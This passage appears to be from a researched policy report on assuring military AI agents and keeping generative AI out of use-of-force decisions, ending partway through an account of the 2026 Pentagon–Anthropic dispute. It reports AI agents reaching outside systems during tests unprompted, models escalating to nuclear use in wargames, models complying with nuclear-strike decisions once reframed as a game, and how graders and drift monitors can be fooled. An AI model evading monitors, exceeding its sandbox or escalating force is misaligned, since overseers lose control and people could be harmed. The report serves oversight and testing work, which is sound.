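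The study is good evidence of gaps in the published methods, but classified programmes may already use better ones. It also does not show how often a command agent would fail, because Richard and colleagues inferred the effects of agents on testing without running any tests.

### Ten claims

From the first seven assumptions, Richard and colleagues derived ten claims that an assurance case for an agent could make.

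| Claim | What testers would have to show |
|---|---|
| Mission envelope | The agent has one limited role in a stated context |
| Correctness over the sequence | They can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable |
| Executable constraints | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect |
| Discrimination | They can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation |
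| Diagnosis | They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified |
| Correction | A correction reaches everything that relied on the wrong information, and in time |
| Composition | They have measured how the whole system differs from its parts |
| Interfaces | They can observe and test the messages between agents |
| Attribution and propagation | They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread |
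| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group |

The ten include no claim that an officer can supervise the system effectively. Richard and colleagues left this out because it requires experiments on people, which their documents did not cover. The omission matters a great deal because the Pentagon's main public assurance about Agent Network is that commanders stay in charge.

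Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents behaves. They think that, as methods mature, testers can support narrower claims about a bounded mission envelope, correctness judged over a whole sequence of steps, executable constraints and measured variation between runs.

### Why a battlefield is harder to specify than a road

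A mission envelope is a scenario bound, the military counterpart of an operational design domain. For the force-allocation system, it might permit recommendations about supply and maintenance units in one theatre, based on reports less than six hours old. It would exclude any unit in contact with the enemy. Outside the envelope, the staff would allocate units by hand.

Engineers of automated vehicles can list the weather, road types and speeds a car should handle, then sample test scenarios from that list. Richard and colleagues doubt that commanders can describe a contested battlefield as fully. Unlike the weather, an enemy can deliberately exploit a system's weaknesses. An enemy who learns that a system relies on radio reports can jam or forge them. A runtime monitor may detect missing reports, but it is much less likely to detect a good forgery because successful deception looks like normal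 operation.

Test results may not hold in a new place, even without an enemy interfering. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs, and its operators might not notice that it was performing worse.

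They recommend tools with a clear job, such as software that works out which areas an observer can see from a given point. They worry about early products that offered a single "battle buddy" to identify enemy units, research countries, draft plans and send commands to vehicles. A user who talks to such an assistant in ordinary language may easily push it beyond the tasks anyone has tested.

Probasco and colleagues also separate predictions based on well-understood physics from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but an enemy's next move is partly unpredictable no matter how much data the software has. The relevant data are also scarce and often misleading, because wars are rare and armies hide what they are doing. If "predictive targeting" means forecasting what an enemy will do, it is one of the uses that need the most scrutiny.

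The Georgetown research centre CSET recommended in 2025 that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such systems. This is sensible because a commander knows the current operation better than a distant software office does. But the commander also has the strongest reason to loosen these limits when the operation goes badly.

### Judging every step

An agent can reach a good answer through faulty steps. The force-allocation system might recommend the right unit based on a three-day-old readiness report, or cancel another unit's transport while working out its plan. A tester who looks only at the recommendation would miss both problems. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record the agent's whole sequence of steps, including which tools it used, in what order and with what information.

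Small error rates add up over a long sequence. Suppose an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 50 right is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About 39% of its runs would contain at least one error. To complete 99% of runs without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

Real errors are seldom independent, because each step builds on the ones before. With a 1% error rate at each of 50 steps, the share of perfect runs could be as low as 50%, if no run contained two errors, or as high as 99%, if all the errors fell in the same few runs. An agent may also repair some of its mistakes. If errors were independent and the agent repaired half of them, about 78% of runs would finish with no uncorrected error. Multiplying error rates is therefore useful as a warning, but testers have to measure complete runs.

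People are slow to read thousands of such records, so developers increasingly use a second model to grade them. Richard and colleagues consider these graders useful for sorting cases but not for certification. In one benchmark they cite, no grader did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence what an agent writes could exploit that weakness.

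### Rules that software can enforce

Ordinary software can check the most dangerous actions against a rule before they take effect, as RoboGuard does with a robot's plan. A rule for the force-allocation system might forbid screening units from changing tasks within 24 hours of an attack unless the commander approves the change by name. That would stop the disastrous proposal in the scenario, regardless of why the agent made it.

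The rule relies on accurate records, so if an officer has not yet entered that the unit is screening, the software will allow the move. Such a rule also checks only what the system proposes, so it cannot catch an omission, such as a missing warning that nobody is guarding the left flank.

Richard and colleagues also argue that a commander's goal, such as "keep enough forces in reserve", is less precise than the property software would have to check. They therefore recommend enforcing the edges of the mission envelope, where precise rules are possible, and relying on other kinds of evidence for mission-level judgement.

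### Measuring variation and counting failures

The same agent can produce different plans from the same starting point. Testers can measure this variation by running one task many times with the same model, tools, settings and initial memory. Without that measurement, they cannot tell whether a difference in later tests reflects a real change in the agent's behavior or only this variation.

For example, the force-allocation system might recommend committing a reserve unit early in 24 of 200 runs, or 12%. A month later, the testers repeat the task 50 times. If 8 runs recommend it, that is little evidence of a change, because an unchanged system would produce 8 or more about a quarter of the time. If 12 do, the testers should investigate, because an unchanged system would produce 12 or more only a little over 1% of the time.

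Rare, serious failures are much harder to measure. If an agent fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper limit on p, which is close to 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

A large organisation reaches a million uses quickly. Williams reports in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that Pentagon staff already run about 25,000 agent sessions a day on unclassified networks. Most of these sessions are for office work, but a command system used at the same rate would reach a million sessions in 40 days.

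The calculation also requires tests that are independent and representative of real use, and tests of agents are often neither. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 30 situations, each run 100 times. If the results within a situation have a correlation of 0.1, a standard rough correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 3,000 tests are then equivalent to about 275 independent tests, and the upper limit rises to 1.1%, or 11,000 failures in a million uses. Adding new situations would help much more than repeating the old ones. No statistical correction can account for situations that an enemy will create but the tests leave out.

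### Why evidence needs an expiry date

Test results normally stay valid until somebody changes the system, but an agent's memory can make them invalid sooner. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences. It doesn't mark which items are observations and which are guesses, so an incoming officer could mistake a week-old guess about a submarine for a sighting. Because nobody has updated the software, nothing prompts a new test.

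Wiping the agent's memory at each handover would restore the system that the testers approved, but the memory is there to provide continuity between watches. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it a sample of the live inputs. If its answers start to differ from the working system's, accumulated memory may be the cause, though someone still has to judge which answer is better.

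They propose that evidence should have expiry conditions and an owner. Approval of the force-allocation system could lapse after 60 days, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, a new unit's database joins the system or routine test results fall outside the measured variation. A named officer would then have to renew the approval or switch the system off. The 60-day limit is a guess, and Richard and colleagues say nobody has yet established how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test.

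Deciding who is responsible for each agent may be the harder part. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an intelligence security official who said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was not part of the Agent Network programme, but the article also reports that Pentagon staff have created more than 100,000 agents. Most of these should probably shut off automatically unless someone renews their approval.

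### Looking for emergent behaviour among agents

A group of agents can behave in ways that testing each one alone would not reveal. In Richard and colleagues' planning scenario, one agent works out supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the three plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. The contradiction appears only when a coordinating agent combines them. Staff officers used to find such conflicts by talking to each other, and using agents removes those conversations.

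Errors can also come to seem more certain as agents pass information to one another. One agent might report possible movement near a bridge, a second might summarise this as movement near the bridge, and a third might tell the commander that the enemy is heading for it. Although no agent has invented anything outright, the report to the commander leaves out the original uncertainty.

Testers can use interaction tests to look for these problems before deployment. They can insert a known error into one agent's message and watch whether the others correct it, ignore it or pass it on. They can also vary how the agents work together. Ten design choices with three options each give 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of options. This smaller set is enough only if failures arise from pairs of options, and Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has confirmed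 this for groups of agents.

Attackers can also exploit combinations of models. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, each of two models gave unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it is a good reason to attack the whole group of models during tests.

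Subtler effects may be too small to detect. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs of the same design. Such tests also need a secure environment. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) mentions incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems during tests without being instructed to attack them.

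Monitoring continues the search after deployment. Software can track how often agents use each tool, how they divide work and whether their messages change. A monitor that regularly updates its baseline can miss a slow decline. If it compares each week with the last and raises an alarm at a change of three percentage points, an error rate that climbs one point a week will never trigger it. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing behaviour with a fixed baseline.

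Fielding the agents in stages limits the damage they can do while this evidence accumulates. They might first receive live data while nobody acts on their advice, then advise on supply moves, and only later on combat units. Army Cyber Command has taken a similar approach with its network agents. MeriTalk reports that the command started with a handful of roles in April 2026 and has since planned the agents for an entire cyber protection team, with people checking the work daily. However, success in quiet conditions is poor evidence of how the agents will perform in a war, when the enemy is trying to make them fail.

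### Whether officers would catch the errors

Officers, like doctors, can place too much trust in a computer's recommendations, a tendency called automation bias. Richard and colleagues review research in which more automation improved routine performance but left people slower to notice failures and worse at recovering from them. Officers also have the least time to intervene when fighting is most intense. If proposals arrive once a minute, an officer with other work to do has less than a minute to review each one.

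Language models may make this worse. CSET warns that they can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it, which makes people more likely to accept a bad recommendation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, argues that models are most fragile and automation bias is strongest in the same conditions that make military autonomy most useful, such as speed and lost communications. The report is about weapons that act on their own, but its point about speed applies equally to advice.

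More errors can get through with a more accurate system if the officer reviewing its proposals becomes less vigilant. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are bad and an alert officer catches 90% of the bad ones, two get through. If an improved system makes only 10 bad proposals in 1,000, but the officer has come to trust it and catches half of them, five get through.

Approval rates can't show whether officers are checking proposals, because they rise both when a system improves and when officers stop checking. Richard and colleagues want armies to record how often officers reject proposals and why. Armies would learn more by inserting proposals with known faults during exercises and counting how many the officers catch. The test should include officers at the end of a long shift.

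### What the UK requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) comes closer to compulsory bounds than the American guidance does. It covers software that develops courses of action or allocates tasks, so it would apply to a force-allocation agent. Teams must define the system's operating context and have measures to "constrain or bound" its behaviour. These limits may concern place, time or function.

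The directive also addresses several weaknesses that Richard and colleagues later described. Confidence in a system's performance must match the risk of failure. Teams must consider emergent effects between connected systems and analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Each major part of the ministry must provide an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check, and each has now appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

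Under JSP 936, the level of risk determines who must approve each use. Minor and moderate risks stay within one part of the ministry, major ones go to a defence-wide body, and severe and critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable uses, because the ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does.

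A weakness of this procedure is that teams rate the risk that would remain if their controls were "working as intended", when often nobody has established that an agent's controls work. A team that is too confident in its constraints could rate a dangerous system as moderate and so avoid the people best placed to challenge it. It would be safer to rate the system as if its least proven control had failed.

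The ministry also describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and lets teams that cannot yet comply assess the extra risk and plan how to comply. The second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a training tool that the ministry's scientists helped create. Outsiders therefore cannot see how strictly teams rate their systems.

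### The cost of delay and the cost of weak evidence

Waiting for better evidence has risks. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 soldiers using the Maven system did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. Even if the true reduction in staff is much smaller, a commander without such tools may learn of an attack too late. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said at the conference covered by MeriTalk that the Army cannot hold back because of "potential fears" when adversaries using the technology will not.

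An enemy's progress makes delay riskier, but it doesn't make an untested agent more reliable. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 also measures labour, not the quality of the decisions.

It is fair to compare an agent with the staff it would assist or replace, since people also miss reports and misread maps. JSP 936 requires teams to consider the performance of the existing method. If officers make a serious mistake in 2% of allocations, an agent shown in tests to make one in at most 0.1% would be a great improvement, provided the tests resembled real operations and the agent's mistakes were no worse than theirs.

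Demanding much stronger evidence before any use would often amount to a ban. Establishing an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate requires about 3 million tests without a failure, or 82 years of testing at 100 tests a day. Doubling the number of tests only halves the limit, so after the first few thousand, testers will usually learn more from a cautious trial in service than from another month in the laboratory.

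How long an army waits before using an agent should therefore depend on whether people can undo its mistakes. If the force-allocation system sends a maintenance unit to the wrong place, someone can send it back the next day, so an army could reasonably start using the system for such moves after a few thousand varied tests. But nobody can undo the loss of a screening unit an hour before an attack. For moves that risk such a loss, the staff should keep making their own plan without seeing the agent's, and the commander should compare the two.

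## Keeping generative AI out of decisions to use force

The strictest scenario bound is exclusion, which keeps a model out of a certain kind of decision under all conditions. It has a great advantage over the bounds on command agents, because an inspector only has to confirm that the model plays no part in the decision, not measure how often it fails. The main difficulty is agreeing on where the decision begins. It is fairly easy to keep a model away from the command to fire, and hardly anyone objects to doing so for nuclear weapons. Excluding it from the advice behind that command is much harder, and most of the rules in force don't attempt it.

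### A proposal to prohibit generative AI in weapons

The broadest proposal is in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025). Mary Cummings is an engineering professor at George Mason University and was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots. She wants government agencies and non-governmental organisations to prohibit the use of generative AI "to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", whether the model runs on the weapon or elsewhere. The prohibition would last until hallucinations can be modelled and predicted and developers have access to real-world test facilities.

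Her argument starts from how much judgement different tasks require. Conventional software and older kinds of machine learning already do well at tasks that take skill, such as keeping a drone in balanced flight, and tasks that take rules, such as following a mission checklist. A drone needs what she calls knowledge when no stored rule fits the situation, as when a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 in 2023 and damaged its propeller. Some situations call for expertise because even the basic facts are in dispute. Her example is a factory in Iraq that the United States bombed in 1991. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk factory, but the US reported that it made biological weapons, and people still argue about whether it was a legitimate target.

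Cummings claims that generative AI cannot reason reliably in situations that need knowledge or expertise, and that its hallucinations add uncertainty where there is already too much. She doesn't think a supervisor can make up for this, because weapons act too quickly and operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure may start accepting whatever the system recommends.

The prohibition would cover much more than firing. Cummings would exclude generative AI from targeting and considers it unready for weapons "even as an assistive tool". She extends this judgement to all safety-critical systems, by which she means any that can injure people, even indirectly. Taken literally, that would rule out using generative AI for Utah's prescription renewals and probably as a document assistant at Diablo Canyon. She does not rule out using it for translation, back-office work or brainstorming.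 Drones could also keep their conventional autopilots and image classifiers, under human supervision.

### How well the evidence supports her

Many of the figures Cummings cites come from studies of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In separate studies, it produced a successful plan in about 12% of attempts, produced a correct route in 10.3%, and invented 28.6% of its references in scientific writing. Current models are far better at planning and mathematics, so these figures are poor evidence of what models can do now.

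Her condition for lifting the prohibition is more durable, because it concerns whether anyone can predict errors, which is different from how many there are. Suppose a model that describes drone images is wrong 1% of the time overall. That average could hide a large difference between conditions:

overall error rate = Σ (share of images taken in condition c × error rate in condition c)

If a model is wrong about 1% of all images but only 0.1% of the 90% that show clear scenes, it must be wrong about 9.1% of the smoky ones. An army that knew this could ban the model's use in smoke, which is an ordinary scenario bound, but it could not tell when to stop trusting the model if it knew only the 1% average. Cummings never specifies how accurate the predictions would have to be, so a government could declare the condition met whenever it liked.

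Her argument from randomness is weaker. She writes that neural networks give different outputs every time, even for the same input. But a trained network usually computes the same scores for the same input, and a language model's answers vary mainly because of sampling, which the operator can switch off. Switching it off would not make the model safe to arm, because it would still hallucinate and would repeat the same hallucinations for the same inputs.

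Cummings's best evidence concerns self-driving cars. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. About half involved possible false detections, in which a car braked for something that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% involved objects the car had missed, and 7% involved bad plans. Engineers had anticipated only the last two kinds of failure. Nobody recognised the first two, which account for 83% of the crashes, until the cars were on public roads.

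Some of the sudden stops may have been justified, and the cars' software differs from a language model. But the data show how little a developer may know about a neural network's failures before using it in the real world, which is a good reason to distrust a weapon tested only in simulation.

### Prohibition or stricter testing

In the 2026 paper, Cummings recommends "rigorous governance and testing protocols rather than outright bans" for AI-enabled weapons. The recommendation covers all AI, including the conventional kinds that she thinks drones use well, so it is less of a reversal than it seems. She still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

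However, her reason for rejecting a general ban is in tension with the earlier proposal. She considers a ban impractical because the same AI can run a weapon, a smart home device or the route planner in a commercial aircraft. This is also true of generative AI, since one language model can both draft letters and rank targets. The two papers are easier to reconcile if the prohibition applies to a use rather than the technology, as a scenario bound does. For example, an army can forbid a model in its targeting cell but still use it in the personnel office.

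Cummings expects little from human supervision in either paper. In the later one, she calls for "meaningful human certification", in which people establish before deployment that a system is fit for a task, because nobody can oversee a weapon that moves faster than they can react. Certification would require physical test ranges, which she proposes that governments and companies fund jointly. She acknowledges in the first paper that developers cannot make these systems reliable without exposing them to real conditions, and that doing so in combat is reckless. Test ranges would also help with this problem.

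In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), Vincent Boulanin, who directs AI research at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, largely agrees with her about the technology but not about what to do. He also gives more weight to the possible benefits. A model that can interpret a whole scene might help a weapon recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. But the same model could misread a gesture from a culture that its training data hardly covered, or turn a spoken order into a plan the commander did not intend.

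He considers a pause reasonable until someone can properly evaluate these systems, but he doesn't pursue the idea because the United States, China and Russia would probably reject a pause, and would doubt each other's word if they agreed to one. He prefers limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on the area, duration and scale of its operations, which the weapon should not be able to change without human control. He also wants a defined use for each system and new validation after every significant update.

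One measure on Boulanin's list is that armed forces should not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and control its effects as the law of war requires. This may be stricter than it looks, because he also writes that no robust method exists for evaluating how reliable generative AI is. If he is right, the rule would exclude generative AI from many attacks without anyone having to agree to a pause.

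His political objection is strongest against an agreement between rivals. One country can keep generative AI out of its own weapons without trusting anyone else, though it risks falling behind if the technology turns out to work. That risk seems small for functions that conventional software already performs well, and larger for functions that older methods handle badly, such as understanding a scene.

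### Models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations that put models, including earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of a country's weapons. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games used seven scenarios, including a race for minerals and a threat to overthrow the government.

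On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options. Eight were concessions, one was a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures, and ten were nuclear. The nuclear options ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received descriptions of the options but not the numbers that Payne used to rank them.

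Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threats against cities in 76%. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Strategic nuclear threat or above | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

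The 95% figure may be somewhat too high. It appears to count every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those are only threats. Payne mentions three occasions when such a threat did not bring the full consequences of nuclear war because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games in which nobody went further, the true figure would be 17 of 21, or 81%, which is still very high.

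No model ever chose a concession. The most conciliatory action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. After any nuclear action, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it rarely reached the level of tactical nuclear use and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. A tester who saw only the games without a deadline could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

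### What taking an action off the menu would fix

A designer could delete the nuclear strikes from the list of options. This limits the model's actions very well, because no prompt can make a model launch a weapon it has no connection to. A trained refusal is much weaker. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study of nine models, reports that several refused when researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

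Deleting an option does not make the remaining advice cautious. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.5 for a limited nuclear strike, 0.3 for a nuclear threat, 0.15 for a conventional attack and 0.05 for a ceasefire offer. If software removes the strike and rescales the rest, the threat rises to 0.6, the attack to 0.3 and the ceasefire to 0.1, so the model recommends a threat most of the time. In Payne's games a threat seldom made the other side back down, so a leader who took this advice could end up in a crisis where a human orders the nuclear strike that the software had removed from the model's options.

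The three games that ended in full strategic nuclear war show another limit. Payne's software occasionally made a nuclear-level action one to three steps more severe, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in another, and the software turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose such an attack deliberately. Removing all-out war from the models' options would have prevented only one of the three cases.

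*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions how Payne designed and interpreted these accidents. The two-to-one ratio is not evidence of real accident rates, because Payne set the probability himself, at 5% to 15% for each nuclear-level action. At 10%, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. But the games illustrate that a model's advice can be dangerous without recommending the forbidden act, because the closer it brings two countries to war, the less has to go wrong for war to start.

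An adviser that writes free text, instead of choosing from a fixed menu of options, could describe a strike in a paragraph of analysis. The only way to prevent this would be to check the text, which is prone to error.

### Whether the games reveal anything about the models

The most serious objection to these results is that the games may push models to escalate. In the prompt for one scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive, that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that escalates after reading this may only be following instructions.

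The scoring also favored escalation. Each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side that made a concession lost more territory than one that held still. The models had to infer this from the results, but the scenarios also warned them repeatedly that backing down would be disastrous, so it is not very surprising that they never conceded anything.

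Payne replies that the same prompts produced very different behaviour. Each model played both countries and kept its own style whichever one it played. In one scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This shows that the model matters as well as the prompt, but not how often any of these models would recommend nuclear use in a realistic crisis. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines included those about national survival.

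In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer a small counterexample. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war even after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, but nuclear war followed when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

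They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in the goals and the form of the moves. They propose testing these two factors separately, with one fixed model and one scenario, in a few hundred runs. With 400 runs, each combination would get 100. If half of those ended in nuclear use, the 95% margin of error would be about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large effect, and the test is cheap enough that a defence ministry should want the result before it buys a model to advise on crises.

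An explicit goal is not unusual, though. Governments usually enter a crisis wanting something, and an officer who consults a model will probably tell it what they want. If goals cause the escalation, that would be a reason to worry about ordinary use. The language of the prompt can also affect a model's recommendation. The nine-model study fixed the first nine rounds of a game and prompted each model in different languages to decide only the tenth. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

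Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models provide data about models but reveal very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it. These are good reasons not to use such games to predict what presidents will do, but deciding whether to exclude models from decisions to use force requires data about models, which the games provide.

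The lack of a human baseline is a bigger problem. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and Panda and Reddie note that people in wargames may also be too willing to use nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a US-China game without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Running more games with the same model won't supply a human baseline, because every run shares that model's biases. League and Dawson's AI players, for example, always had France invade Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

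None of these studies measured whether leaders with a model's advice escalate more than leaders without it, so the simulations don't prove that AI advice would make a crisis worse. They do show that a model's advice can depend heavily on a deadline, a goal or a language, which makes the model a poor adviser on nuclear use until someone can predict those effects.

### The rules in force

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or ban autonomous weapons. The directive is therefore looser than Cummings's account, which says the department insists on having a human in the loop.

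The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, must pass realistic tests but does not normally need the senior review. The directive has no separate rules for generative AI, so a language model and an ordinary image classifier face the same requirements.

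As department policy, the directive is easier to change than a statute. Congress has required the department to report changes to it, but not to keep it. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can also waive requirements that are not in a statute. (Some AI companies set their own limits on autonomous weapons.)

Commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer in tone. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither commitment includes a way to verify the other country's compliance, and both would allow a model that only advises a president.

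The Biden administration went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. "Informing" would include intelligence assessments and warnings of attack. But the human in the loop may still be reading a model's summary, and a later administration can replace the review.

International rules on other weapons remain weak. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2019 they adopted guiding principles that, as Boulanin notes, make military personnel responsible for the use of force. They later gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The group's drafts concern weapons that identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. The talks operate by consensus,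 so any state can block a result. By the end of 2025 they had produced no binding treaty.

### A model that ranks targets

A language model in an army's targeting cell might read 400 intelligence reports each night, identify 60 possible targets and rank them by military importance. The model could not fire anything, and an officer would see the top ten targets, each with a short justification, and approve or reject them.

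One night the model confuses two buildings with similar names and ranks a clinic third, describing it as an ammunition store. The justification is clear and plausible. Checking it against the original reports would take the officer 15 minutes, so checking all ten would take two and a half hours. If the cell has half an hour, the officer can check only two, and the clinic may well not be one of them.

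The rules treat this model very differently.

| Rule | Does it cover the ranking model? |
|---|---|
| Cummings's proposed prohibition | Yes. It would forbid the model, since it covers targeting and assistive tools |
| Boulanin's proposed measures | Yes. They would permit it within limits on targets, area and time, after testing for this use |
| Directive 3000.09 | Clearly, only if the model is part of a weapon system. It would then normally count as semi-autonomous, because the officer selects the targets |
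| US and US-China nuclear commitments | Only if the decision concerns nuclear weapons, and then they require human control without excluding advice |
| Draft UN text on autonomous weapons | Probably not, because a human intervenes before the attack |
| JSP 936, the UK directive on military AI | Yes, for British forces. The level of risk determines who must approve the use |
| The law of war | Yes. It governs the attack whatever tools the officer used, and requires feasible steps to verify the target |

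Directive 3000.09 explicitly allows semi-autonomous weapons to point out possible targets to operators and to prioritise selected targets. That made sense for a radar that marks incoming aircraft for an operator to judge. It fits a language model less well, because the model also writes the reasons the operator uses to judge its suggestion.

Supporters of such a tool can fairly reply that exhausted analysts also confuse buildings, and may not be able to read 400 reports in a night. A model might find a mention of a school in report 312 that everyone else had missed. This is a good argument for letting software read the reports, but a weaker one for letting it choose which ten sites the officer considers for attack.

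The army could measure how much the model influences officers' decisions. In an exercise, it could show officers the same site at different places in the list, with everything else unchanged. If they approve the site 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes eighth, the ranking accounts for a difference of 50 percentage points. The model would then be directing force to a large extent, even if the rules call it an adviser. That label would be fair if the site's rank made almost no difference. The army should also plant false justifications, like the faulty proposals in exercises for command agents, because officers could ignore the ranking and still believe the model's justifications.

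A safer design would keep the model as a search tool but not let it choose targets. An officer would name a site, the model would find every report that mentions it, and conventional software would display the original passages along with any protected buildings nearby. Two officers would then decide separately whether the site was a lawful target. The model could still miss a report, so the officers would need other ways of checking, but it could no longer put a clinic on the target list. This would be slower than approving ten ready-made targets, but the army can usually wait to attack a building, since it cannot move.

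## The 2026 dispute over AI companies' limits on military use

Governments write the rules on the use of force, but a company that supplies a model can add its own limits. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove the limits that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had placed on two military uses. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed from military systems. The dispute is a hard test of limiting a model's use by contract, because Anthropic could not see whether the military followed its terms, and the military was powerful enough to demand new ones.

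### From a contract to an ultimatum

The fullest public chronology is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million while both prohibitions were in place.

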